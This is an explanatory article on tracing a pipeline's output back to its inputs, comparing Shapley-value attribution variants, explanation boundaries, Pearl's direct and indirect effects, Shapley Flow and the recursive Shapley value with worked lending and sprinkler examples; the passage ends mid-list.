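# Tracing the Output of a Multi-Stage System Back to Its Inputs: Flow-Based and Graph-Based Attribution

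## What does it mean to trace an output back through a pipeline?

Attribution divides credit for an output, or for a change in it, among the things that produced it. In the simplest case, a single model turns some numbers into a prediction, and the attribution method gives each input number a share of that prediction. Many working systems are instead pipelines of several components, some of which take the outputs of others as inputs. A component can be a trained model, a fixed rule, a program that retrieves documents, or a language model working as an agent. Flow-based and graph-based attribution methods trace credit for a pipeline's output back through its components.

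*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) simulates a consumer lending pipeline of three models. One turns data about possible fraud into a fraud score, and another turns an applicant's credit history into a credit score. The bank's own model combines both scores with some of the bank's own data to predict whether the applicant is a good risk. Suppose the bank refuses a loan because of that prediction and the applicant asks why. An explanation of the bank's model alone can name only that model's inputs, such as the credit score. But the score is itself the output of a model the applicant has never seen, and the explanation doesn't show whether the problem was a missed payment, a short history or a mistake in the file. An explanation that continued back through the score models could name the facts behind the scores, such as the number of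 months since a recent delinquency. Lenders have a practical reason to care about this, because the official commentary of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, covers the "statement of specific reasons" that goes with a credit refusal.

### Traces, interventions and baselines

The raw material is a trace, the record of what every component received and produced in one run. For the refused loan, the trace contains the fraud data, the credit history, both scores, the bank's own data and the final prediction. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables or components directly affect which others. The graph describes the pipeline in general, while the trace holds the values for one applicant. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, an audit of a pipeline for spotting illicit cryptocurrency payments, write each component as a function:

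$$o_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, \varepsilon_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of component $i$, $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the outputs of its parents (the components with an arrow into it), and $\varepsilon_i$ is the component's own randomness, such as a language model's sampling. A component that applies a fixed rule has no $\varepsilon_i$.

An intervention sets one variable, or one component's output, to a chosen value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Anyone with access to a pipeline can do this directly. For example, they can pause the run after the credit model, change a score of 540 to 700, and let the bank's model run on the new score. Researchers with only observational data cannot rerun events this way, so they need extra assumptions to estimate the same quantities.

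Overwriting an entry shows what the software would do with a different number, but not what would happen if the applicant paid off a card, which might change several entries in the file at once. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most attributions count as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

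Attribution also needs a baseline, a reference input $x'$ to compare with the actual input $x$. Most methods divide up the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, so the choice of baseline can change the explanation. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. With a baseline drawn from the general population, his age and gender received much of the credit. When they compared the same man with other older men, using the same model, gender dropped out of the explanation, age received less credit and physical activity became much more important. Likewise, an applicant who asks why the bank refused them could get one answer relative to the average applicant and another relative to people the bank only just accepted, and both could be correct.

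### What can receive the credit

Several kinds of thing can receive credit. Original inputs are facts that enter the pipeline from outside, such as a missed payment. Intermediate values are what one component passes to the next, such as the score of 540. Edges are the arrows of the graph, and crediting them is useful when a fact reaches the output by two routes. If the missed payment was on an account at the same bank, it may affect both the credit score and the bank's own data, and a single number for the payment does not show how much credit belongs to each route. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) therefore assigns credit to edges. A variable's total credit is then the sum of the credits on its outgoing edges.

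The remaining candidates are the components themselves, which are easy to confuse with their outputs. An auditor measures the score's credit by comparing 540 with some other score, but measures the credit model's credit by comparing the pipeline with a version in which that model is off. Somebody has to decide what the bank's model receives when the credit model is off. If the bank uses a default score of 550, the credit model may get almost no credit for this refusal, because switching it off barely changes the bank's input, even though the score of 540 was decisive compared with a score of 700. The auditor also can't add the missed payment's credit to the score's credit, because part of the payment's influence passes through the score and would be counted twice.

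All of these questions are local, since they concern one output in one case. Global methods measure averages over many cases. For example, SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey include as a borderline case, divides a model's predictive performance over a whole dataset among its input features. Averages can hide differences between groups of cases, so Chaughule and colleagues report credit for each group separately, because the same component may add false alarms in one group and correct catches in another. Attribution to training data or stages of training, which Zhang, Du and colleagues take up in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2026), is a different question because it concerns how a model came to be as it is, rather than what a finished pipeline did with one input.

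### Lineage is not a list of causes

Organisations that handle a lot of data often keep lineage records, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as records of a data element's journey through its sources, transformations and destinations. Lineage shows what one stage passed to another, but not whether what was passed made any difference. Database researchers encountered this problem well before language-model agents existed.

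*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) describes a user who searches a film database for the genres of films by the director Tim Burton. The search returns fantasy and horror, as expected, but also "Music" and "Musical". The lineage of these two surprising answers contains 137 database records. All of them had some part in producing the answers, so listing them all explains little.

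To narrow down the lineage, Meliou and colleagues consider what happens when records are deleted. A record is a counterfactual cause if deleting it alone removes the answer, and an actual cause if deleting it removes the answer once some other set of records has been deleted. Tim Burton's one musical, *Sweeney Todd*, is only an actual cause of "Musical". The user had searched by surname, and two other directors called Burton, David and Humphrey, had also made musicals, so deleting *Sweeney Todd* removes the genre only if both of them are deleted too. Ranking causes by how few other deletions they need puts *Sweeney Todd* and the three Burtons at the top. This shows that the query was ambiguous, which was hard to see in the full lineage.

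The same gap exists in pipelines of agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that a log can show that an agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have differed without it. Showing that requires more evidence, such as the result of replaying the run with the message altered. They are equally cautious about a language model's stated reasons, because these are also outputs in the trace. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions.

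*SETA* (2026), a method for locating faults in systems of several AI components, starts from the observation that the first component to fail visibly may not be the source of the fault. An earlier component can pass on an error too subtle for the checks on its output to catch.

### Why accuracy and ablation do not settle it

Engineers usually evaluate a pipeline by how often its final output is right. This measures the pipeline as a whole, which can do well even if one of its components, perhaps the most expensive one, never affects a decision. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a chain of eight language-model agents that helps people formulate prompts. The paper acknowledges that it cannot trace any user-facing result to a particular agent, and its logs give direct evidence on three of the eight. It concludes that claims should be limited to the pipeline as a whole, which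 seems right for that kind of evidence.

The natural next step is ablation, which means removing a component and measuring how far accuracy falls. Chaughule and colleagues object that this measures an average effect and doesn't show which component decided a given case. If removing a component lowers accuracy by two percentage points over 100 cases, the component may have corrected two cases and changed no others, or it may have corrected twelve and made ten wrong. Ablation also cannot distinguish a language-model judge that agrees with a fixed rule from one that copies the score the rule uses.

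One could instead run the ablation on a single case, which helps with the averaging but still fails when components are redundant. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg use a minimal example, a function that returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1 (a logical OR). In lending terms, suppose the bank refuses a loan whenever the fraud check or the credit check raises a flag, and both have done so. The bank would still refuse if either flag were removed, so testing one flag at a time gives both zero credit for the refusal, even though nothing else caused it. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Zhang, Han and colleagues describe this failure to capture interactions as a general weakness of direct perturbation.

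### The Shapley value

The usual remedy comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and attribution methods treat inputs, edges or components as the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the players in the set $S$ are present and the rest are at their baseline values, measured from the output at the full baseline, so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$. A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players can arrive:

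$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ of the $n$ players, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in that order.

The baseline is an applicant with no flags, and the fraud and credit flags can be added in two orders. In either order, the first flag moves the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each flag therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each receives the average, 1/2.

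Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, for which Sarpong and Commey give these standard forms:

- **Efficiency:** all credits add up to the value of the full set of players. For a model with a baseline, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) puts this as a sum equal to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- **Symmetry:** two players who make the same difference to every set of other players receive equal credit.
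- **Dummy:** a player who never makes a difference receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** the credits for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the credits for each game.

The proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms starts with a game that has value 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, players outside the group get nothing, and by symmetry and efficiency, the members share the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines its shares too. For instance, the OR game equals "fraud flag present" plus "credit flag present" minus "both present". The fraud flag gets 1 from the first game, gets 0 from the second and loses 1/2 from the third, so its share is again 1/2.

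The axioms do not specify the players, the baseline, or what it means for a player to be absent. They also compress a lot of information into one number. If the bank had a milder rule and refused only when both flags were up, the Shapley values would again be 1/2 and 1/2, as Sarpong and Commey show for the equivalent function $x_1x_2$. But the applicant could then get the loan by clearing either flag, while under the OR rule clearing only one would still leave the loan refused. Someone who wants to act on the credits needs to know which rule produced them.

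The other difficulty is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation needs the output for every subset of players. That is 16 subsets for four components and about a million for 20 input features. Beyond roughly 20 players, methods have to sample some of the orders or use the structure of the system.

### Flow-based and graph-based methods

Flow-based methods use the pipeline's graph to trace an output back to its inputs. They treat credit as a quantity that travels backwards along the edges, and they require flow conservation, which means that the credit entering an intermediate node must equal the credit leaving it. As an invented example, suppose the bank's model puts an applicant's risk 0.30 above the baseline. The method gives 0.20 of this to the credit score, 0.06 to the fraud score and 0.04 to the applicant's income. It then passes the 0.20 back through the credit model,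 perhaps as 0.15 for missed payments and 0.05 for card balances, and traces the 0.06 to the age of the oldest account. The credits of the original inputs (0.15, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04) still add up to 0.30. In Wang, Wiens and Lundberg's method, conservation follows from two requirements. Efficiency must hold at every explanation boundary (a cut that separates what counts as input from what counts as the model), and an edge on two boundaries must get the same credit from both.

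Graph-based attribution is the wider family of methods. They all rely on knowing which component feeds which, but many pass no conserved quantity along the edges. For example, Chaughule and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide credit for a decision among components. Those credits add up, although nothing flows from one component to the next. They also measure how much of a risk score's effect passes through a language-model judge and how much bypasses it, and those two parts need not sum to the total effect.

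An explanation can satisfy conservation and still be wrong. For example, a method could satisfy it by assigning the credit score's entire 0.20 to whichever item came first in the file. Users also need faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system does when someone intervenes on it. There is reason to doubt that methods are automatically faithful. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement arises because the explanations use different baselines and so address different questions. Checking the rest requires intervening on the system, and removing one input at a time can be misleading. Each of the two flags has a credit of 1/2, but removing either one alone leaves the refusal in place. Only removing both shows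 that they mattered.

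## Should credit go to the first cause or to the last input before the model?

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg introduce this question with an example adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model predicts how likely a pavement is to be slippery from four inputs: the season, whether it is raining, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, and either of those can wet the pavement. The model's formula uses only the sprinkler and the wet pavement, so the season has no direct effect on the prediction, but a different season could easily have changed it.

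Some invented numbers show how much the choice of method matters. Suppose that half of all days fall in a rainy season, when it always rains, and that a badly set timer runs the sprinkler only in that season. Rain, sprinkler and wet pavement then always occur together. The model's prediction is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2\times\text{sprinkler} + 0.6\times\text{wet pavement}$$

This is 0.9 in the rainy season, 0.1 in the dry season and 0.5 on average. Here is how four methods divide the 0.4 by which a rainy-season prediction exceeds the average:

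| Method | Season | Rain | Sprinkler | Wet pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

All four are Shapley values whose players are the model's input variables, an approach usually known as SHAP. They differ in the orders they average over and in the value function, which is the rule for computing $v(S)$ when only the variables in $S$ are present. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution. (The formulas below leave the average prediction in $v(S)$, since it cancels out of every marginal contribution.)

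### Four ways to divide the credit

Independent SHAP, also called marginal or interventional SHAP, draws the absent variables from the data without regard to the ones that are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the actual values of the variables in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the others. Switching on the sprinkler doesn't wet the pavement, whose state still comes from a randomly chosen day. A variable can therefore get credit only if the formula uses it, and the method misses any influence that passes through another input. The method also runs the model on impossible inputs, such as a dry pavement in the rain. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) give the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband" in *Asymmetric Shapley values*.

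On-manifold SHAP avoids impossible inputs by drawing the absent variables only from cases that match the present ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

In the sprinkler example, any one variable reveals the other three. Whichever comes first moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 and the rest add nothing, so each gets a quarter of the 0.4. The season now gets some credit, but the method follows correlations in both directions, so the credits don't show which variable influences which. The method can even credit a variable that has no influence. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average, and $x_2$ gets half of that even though the function doesn't depend on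 it.

Frye and colleagues keep the on-manifold value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Season comes first in every such order, so it gets the whole 0.4. An effect gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are known, which hides the direct influence of any variable that its causes already predict. These asymmetric values do not satisfy the symmetry axiom, but they satisfy the other three. In a model of census incomes, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race before all other variables. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which predict income.

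Causal Shapley values, from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, go back to averaging over all orders but replace observation with intervention:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

The $do$ notation marks an intervention on the variables in $S$, which changes their effects but not their causes. Making it rain wets the pavement but doesn't start the sprinkler, so it raises the average prediction only to 0.8, while switching on the sprinkler raises it to 0.9. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit with bike rentals in Washington on 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C. Independent SHAP attributes both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also credit the season, which reflects that 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

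The drawback is that causes and effects share the credit for any influence that passes between them. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) works through a chain in which X determines M, apart from a little noise, and M determines Y. Causal values split the 0.5 to be explained into 0.25 for X and 0.25 for M. If the chain had another such link, each variable would get only a third of the 0.5, although X would matter as much as before. Heskes and colleagues can separate each credit into a direct and an indirect part. That separation would show that the season's 0.125 is entirely indirect, but not that changing the season alone accounts for the full 0.4.

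Asymmetric and causal values both need causal knowledge from the user. In *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, the user supplies a partial ordering of the variables. For causal values, the user also specifies whether the variables that share each position in the ordering have a hidden common cause. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the strength of causal effects from a graph discovered in the data. An ordering can also reduce computation. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove that asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time in some settings where ordinary SHAP is intractable.

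But orderings can also have odd effects. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. For an output of 1, each input gets 1/4. If the user declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even if the causal link between the inputs has zero strength.

### Where does the model begin?

Wang and colleagues use the explanation boundary to explain much of this disagreement. The boundary is a cut that divides the causal graph into two parts, $D$ and $F$. Variables without causes in the graph must be in $D$, and the final output must be in $F$. Everything in $F$ counts as the model, and the arrows that cross from $D$ to $F$ are its inputs.

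Independent SHAP puts the boundary next to the formula, with all four variables in $D$. Asymmetric values put the boundary right after the season. Rain, sprinkler and pavement then become internal parts of a larger model whose only input is the season, so the season gets all the credit. A user could also cut the graph in the middle, so that the model consists of the pavement and the formula. With the invented numbers, ordinary Shapley values for this model give 0.15 to the rain and 0.25 to the sprinkler.

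This dispute predates the idea of a boundary. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe independent SHAP as true to the model, because it credits only what the model uses, and on-manifold SHAP as true to the data, because it accounts for correlations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies the central question as whether a variable that cannot change a function's output should count as one of its inputs. In terms of boundaries, the answer depends on which function one means. The season is an input to the larger system of weather, timer, pavement and formula, but not, in any useful sense, to the slipperiness formula alone.

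This works well for asymmetric values. It seems more strained for on-manifold SHAP without a causal graph, where Wang and colleagues have to add an imputed copy of every variable and let each original variable influence all the copies. In the resulting model, a wet pavement can affect the season. Causal Shapley values don't correspond to a single boundary either, since they treat the season and the pavement as players in the same game.

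### Why age can seem to protect against death

Wang and colleagues also compared three of the methods on real data. They trained a model to predict survival from 18 demographic and laboratory measurements of 9,932 people in a US nutrition survey, with a higher output meaning a higher risk of death. One of their examples compares a person aged 40 with a reference person aged 35. Independent SHAP gives age a credit of 0.1, while asymmetric values give it 0.16, mostly because they also count age's effect through blood pressure. On-manifold SHAP gives age −0.26, which would imply that being older lowered this person's risk.

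The negative sign comes from orders in which another variable precedes age. This person had a serum magnesium level of 1.19, and people in the data with that level are on average older than 40. Once the magnesium level is known, the expected age is therefore over 40 and the predicted risk is correspondingly high. Adding the person's actual age, 40, lowers both. Magnesium receives 0.2 of credit, compared with 0.02 under the other two methods.

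The error can also go the other way. For a woman of 51, compared with 100 reference people averaging 50 years old, on-manifold SHAP credited age with +0.23, while the other methods gave −0.07 and −0.08. Wang and colleagues admit that their causal graph for the survey is oversimplified. That casts some doubt on the 0.16, but not on the sign flip, because neither independent nor on-manifold SHAP uses the graph.

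Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe the same problem in a smaller example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose depends on both the carbohydrates eaten and the disease:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

$C$ is carbohydrate in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. If 15% of patients have diabetes, as they assume, a reading of 135 after 60 grams implies about a 66% probability of diabetes. After 100 grams, the same reading implies about 0.3%, because breakfast already explains it. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit for diabetes, even though eating one doesn't prevent the disease. Martin and Haufe propose intervening on the other variables rather than conditioning on them, which gives breakfast no credit.

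### How large are the errors?

In a linear model, one can calculate the right answers exactly. A variable's direct effect is its weight times the difference between its actual and baseline values. For the indirect effect, Wang and colleagues use the change in the output when someone sets the variable to its actual value and everything downstream responds. They measured how far each method's credits were from these answers, averaged over 1,000 test cases and all variables:

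| Mean absolute error | Nutrition, direct | Income, direct | Synthetic, direct | Nutrition, indirect | Income, indirect | Synthetic, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Independent SHAP is exact for direct effects, while asymmetric values are exact for indirect effects only at the variables where the graph starts. On-manifold SHAP is exact for neither. Wang and colleagues' method, which assigns credit to edges, has no error in any column. Any method that gives each variable a single credit must have some error in this comparison, because one number can't match both a variable's direct and indirect effects when they differ. The comparison also omits causal Shapley values.

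In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that asymmetric Shapley values never give a cause a share of the credit for what it achieves jointly with its effects, because the cause is always added before them. They also object that causal Shapley values credit a variable with influence it merely inherited. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on one arrow at a time and adds up the credits on each variable's outgoing arrows.

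To show the difference, they let $X_1$ be random between 0 and 1, let $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus another random amount between 0 and 1, and let the output be the larger of the two. For the input (1, 2), the causal Shapley values are 3/4 and 5/4, while DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2 and so ranks $X_1$, the original cause, first. However, this calculation starts from an output of 0, while their own definition uses the average output, which is 1, as the baseline. From that baseline, the causal Shapley values would be 1/4 and 3/4 and DAG-SHAP would give 1/2 to each, so $X_1$ would still gain credit under DAG-SHAP but would only tie with $X_2$.

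Sun and colleagues also report errors on real data. For a neural network predicting census incomes, the mean error was 0.12 for DAG-SHAP, 0.21 for causal values, 0.29 for independent SHAP, 0.61 for on-manifold SHAP and 0.63 for asymmetric values. On a wage dataset, DAG-SHAP again had the lowest error, at 0.08, but independent SHAP (0.27) did better than causal values (0.52). These figures need some caution because the "correct" credits came from a version of the graph in which each cause is split into one copy per arrow, which builds in much the same principles as DAG-SHAP.

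### Which boundary suits which user?

Developers who want to know what a program does with its inputs have the best reason to credit the last input before the model. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the real world from the number that someone feeds into the program. The number causes the output by construction, so independent SHAP requires no theory of how the world works, and any input with nonzero credit must be one the program uses. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree-based models, default to the independent value function. Independent SHAP may also be easier to understand. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every absent variable separately, although it produces even more impossible inputs.

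Scientists often care more about the process behind the data than about the particular model. Chen, Janizek and their co-authors simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. On-manifold SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than independent SHAP because it spread credit over the group. But a less sparse model with independent SHAP did about as well and took seconds to tune and fit, while the on-manifold estimates took six hours to compute.

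A regulator may need to know the route by which an attribute affects a decision. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions. In the fair one, men did better (62% against 38%) only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the unfair one, the figures were almost the same (64% against 36%), but men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Their test reverses the causal order by putting department before gender, so that gender gets credit only for what department doesn't explain. That credit vanished in the fair case but not in the unfair one. No attribution method can settle whether choice of department is a legitimate route, so the regulator still has to decide that.

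In a test by Chen, Janizek and their co-authors, rankings from independent SHAP helped simulated loan applicants lower their predicted risk of default much faster than on-manifold rankings did. The applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, in a model trained on data from a peer-to-peer lender. But the test favours independent SHAP because it overwrites one entry at a time, which is exactly what independent SHAP measures, whereas paying off a credit card can change several entries. For real applicants, the most useful boundary is probably just after the things they can change, so that paying off the card counts as an input and the entries it alters are part of the model.

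## How can credit be divided along every path and still add up?

A method that credits edges instead of variables doesn't have to choose a single boundary, because one set of edge credits can cover every cut through the graph. But when a variable influences the output along several paths, the method has to divide the variable's credit among them, and the parts should still add up to the change in the output.

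For linear systems, this problem has an old solution. The zoologist Sewall Wright (1934), in *The Method of Path Coefficients*, restated a technique he had first suggested in 1918 for relating the correlations in a system of variables to the functional relations among them. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, illustrate the idea with three equations:

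$$X_2 = 2X_1,\qquad X_3 = 3X_1,\qquad Y = 5X_1 + X_2 + X_3$$

If $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1, $X_2$ rises to 2, $X_3$ rises to 3 and $Y$ rises from 0 to 10. A path's share is the product of the coefficients along it. The direct path contributes 5, the path through $X_2$ contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the path through $X_3$ contributes 3 × 1 = 3, for a total of 10. The shares add up because each equation is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a change along one path doesn't affect what another path contributes.

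### Why direct and indirect effects can both be zero

Non-linear systems lack this property. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defined direct and indirect effects that make sense for them too. Let $X$ go from a baseline value $x^*$ to a new value $x$, and let $Z$ be an intermediate variable. The natural direct effect is the change in $Y$ when $X$ takes its new value but $Z$ keeps its baseline value:

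$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x, Z(x^*)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*))$$

The natural indirect effect is the change in $Y$ when $X$ stays at its baseline but $Z$ takes the value that the new $X$ would have given it:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x^*, Z(x)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*))$$

In the linear example, with $X_2$ and $X_3$ together as $Z$, the direct and indirect effects are each 5 and sum to 10. If instead $X_2 = X_1$ and $Y = X_1X_2$, then $Y$ goes from 0 to 1 when $X_1$ does. But the direct effect is 1 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 × 1 − 0 = 0, so the two effects explain none of the change.

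One of Pearl's examples comes close to these equations. A patient takes aspirin only for the headaches a drug causes, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, recovery is the product of drug and aspirin. The zeros are correct answers to practical questions. For example, a manufacturer who wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work without the aspirin, and for this patient it wouldn't. But the zeros don't help divide the credit for a recovery that has already happened.

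Pearl also proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from $x$ back to $x^*$. In the example, the indirect effect is 0, and withdrawing the drug while the patient keeps taking aspirin changes $Y$ by −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. He admitted that this relationship looks strange, but in linear systems it becomes an ordinary sum of the direct and indirect effects, because reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect.

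This identity amounts to switching on the indirect path first and the direct path second, which gives the direct path all the credit. The opposite order gives it all to the indirect path. Singal and Michailidis consider either choice ad hoc and average the two, so each path gets 1/2. A graph with three paths would have six orders to average. Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value extend this averaging to whole graphs in different ways.

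### Shapley Flow: send messages along one path at a time

In Shapley Flow, Wang and colleagues treat each edge as a channel for messages. An edge sends the current value of its source to its target, and the target computes with the last value that arrived on each incoming edge. At the start, every edge has delivered its baseline value. A history is an ordered list of messages that takes the system from the baseline to the actual input.

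The algorithm generates histories by depth-first search, which means following one path all the way to the output before starting on the next:

1. Begin at the source. If several inputs have changed, add an artificial source with an edge to each of them.
2. Choose an order for the outgoing edges, send a message along the first one and recompute its target.
3. Do the same at the target, and continue until a message reaches the output.
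4. Credit the resulting change in the output to every edge on the path.
5. Return to the most recent fork with an unused edge and carry on until none remain.
6. Repeat for all possible orderings and average the credits.

The credit of a path $p$ is therefore its average marginal contribution over the set $\Pi$ of depth-first orderings:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\left[\nu(\text{paths up to and including } p) - \nu(\text{paths before } p)\right]$$

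Here $\nu$ is the output after the messages on the listed paths have been sent in the order $\pi$. An edge's credit is the sum of the credits of all paths that contain it.

The example $Y = X_1X_2$ has two orderings. If the direct path goes first, $Y$ is the new $X_1$ times the old $X_2$, which is still 0, and the path through $X_2$ then raises it to 1. If the path through $X_2$ goes first, the direct path gets the credit of 1. Each path's credit averages 1/2 over the two orderings.

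Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only assignment that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency must hold at every explanation boundary, and linearity works as it does for the ordinary Shapley value. Under the dummy axiom, an edge gets no credit if its message never changes the output, whatever came before it. Under boundary consistency, an edge that crosses two boundaries gets the same credit at both.

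Flow conservation follows from efficiency and boundary consistency. A boundary just before an intermediate node and one just after it cross the same edges, except that the first crosses the node's incoming edges and the second its outgoing edges. By efficiency, the total credit is the same at both boundaries, and by boundary consistency, so is the credit on each shared edge. The credit entering the node must therefore equal the credit leaving it.

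Boundary consistency is also the reason for the depth-first rule. From outside a boundary, everything inside is treated as a black box that responds as soon as one of its inputs changes. If a node inside the box collected two new inputs before passing anything on, no history at the outer boundary could match that. Wang and colleagues construct a small game in which allowing such histories gives an edge positive credit at one boundary and zero at another. They therefore keep only the histories that are consistent with every boundary, and show that these are exactly the depth-first ones.

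The four axioms don't include symmetry, although the ordinary Shapley value needs it. The uniqueness proof starts with games whose value is 1 if a history begins with a particular sequence of messages and 0 otherwise. Only the last message in the sequence changes the value, so by the dummy axiom its edge gets all the credit. By efficiency, that credit equals the share of histories that begin with the sequence. Calculating this share gives every history the same weight, which provides the equal treatment that usually comes from symmetry.

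In the nutrition survey, Wang and colleagues also compared a white person aged 42 with a Black reference person aged 35. Independent SHAP gave race a credit of −0.06, while asymmetric Shapley values gave it −0.24. The edge credits explained the difference by showing that, in the assumed graph, race also acted through blood pressure, serum magnesium and blood protein. For one person in their census data, all the node-based methods made age seem unimportant, but Shapley Flow showed that age had effects of opposite sign along different edges.

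### The recursive Shapley value: play a game at every node

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) proposed the recursive Shapley value (RSV). It divides the total change in the output node by node, moving from the inputs towards the output. Each edge passes on the new value of its source if it is active and the baseline value if it is inactive.

The first game takes place at an artificial source with an edge to each changed input. Its players are those edges, its payoff is the output, and all edges further down are active. The Shapley value of this game gives each input its share of the total change.

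At any later node $j$, the players are the node's outgoing edges. The value of a set $E_j$ of these edges is the credit that $j$ would have received from upstream if only the edges in $E_j$ had been active:

$$v_j(E_j) = \sum_{i\in P_j}\pi_{ij}(E_j)$$

$P_j$ is the set of parents of $j$, and $\pi_{ij}(E_j)$ is the credit on the edge from $i$ to $j$ in that situation. The Shapley value of this game divides the node's credit among its outgoing edges. The method is recursive because finding $\pi_{ij}(E_j)$ requires replaying the game at $i$, which may require replaying the games at $i$'s parents. The recursion ends at the artificial source, where the payoff is the output.

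The recursion is easy to follow in Wright's kind of linear system. In the example at the start of this section, $X_1$ is the only input and receives the full 10. If its edge to $X_2$ were inactive, $Y$ would rise by only 8, so $X_1$ would receive 8. That edge is therefore worth 2, whichever other edges are active. Likewise, the edge to $X_3$ is worth 3 and the direct edge is worth 5. $X_2$ has only one outgoing edge, so that edge must carry its entire 2.

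A slightly larger example from Singal and colleagues illustrates the four axioms behind RSV. Two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, go from 0 to 1 in this system:

$$X_3 = 5X_1,\quad X_4 = X_2,\quad X_5 = X_2,\quad Y = X_1 + X_3 + 2X_4 + 2X_5$$

$Y$ rises by 10, of which $X_1$ receives 6 and $X_2$ receives 4.

- **Flow conservation:** the 6 that enters $X_1$ leaves as 1 on the direct edge to $Y$ and 5 on the edge to $X_3$.
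- **Flow symmetry:** outgoing edges that are interchangeable in a node's game carry equal credit. $X_2$'s edges to $X_4$ and $X_5$ carry 2 each.
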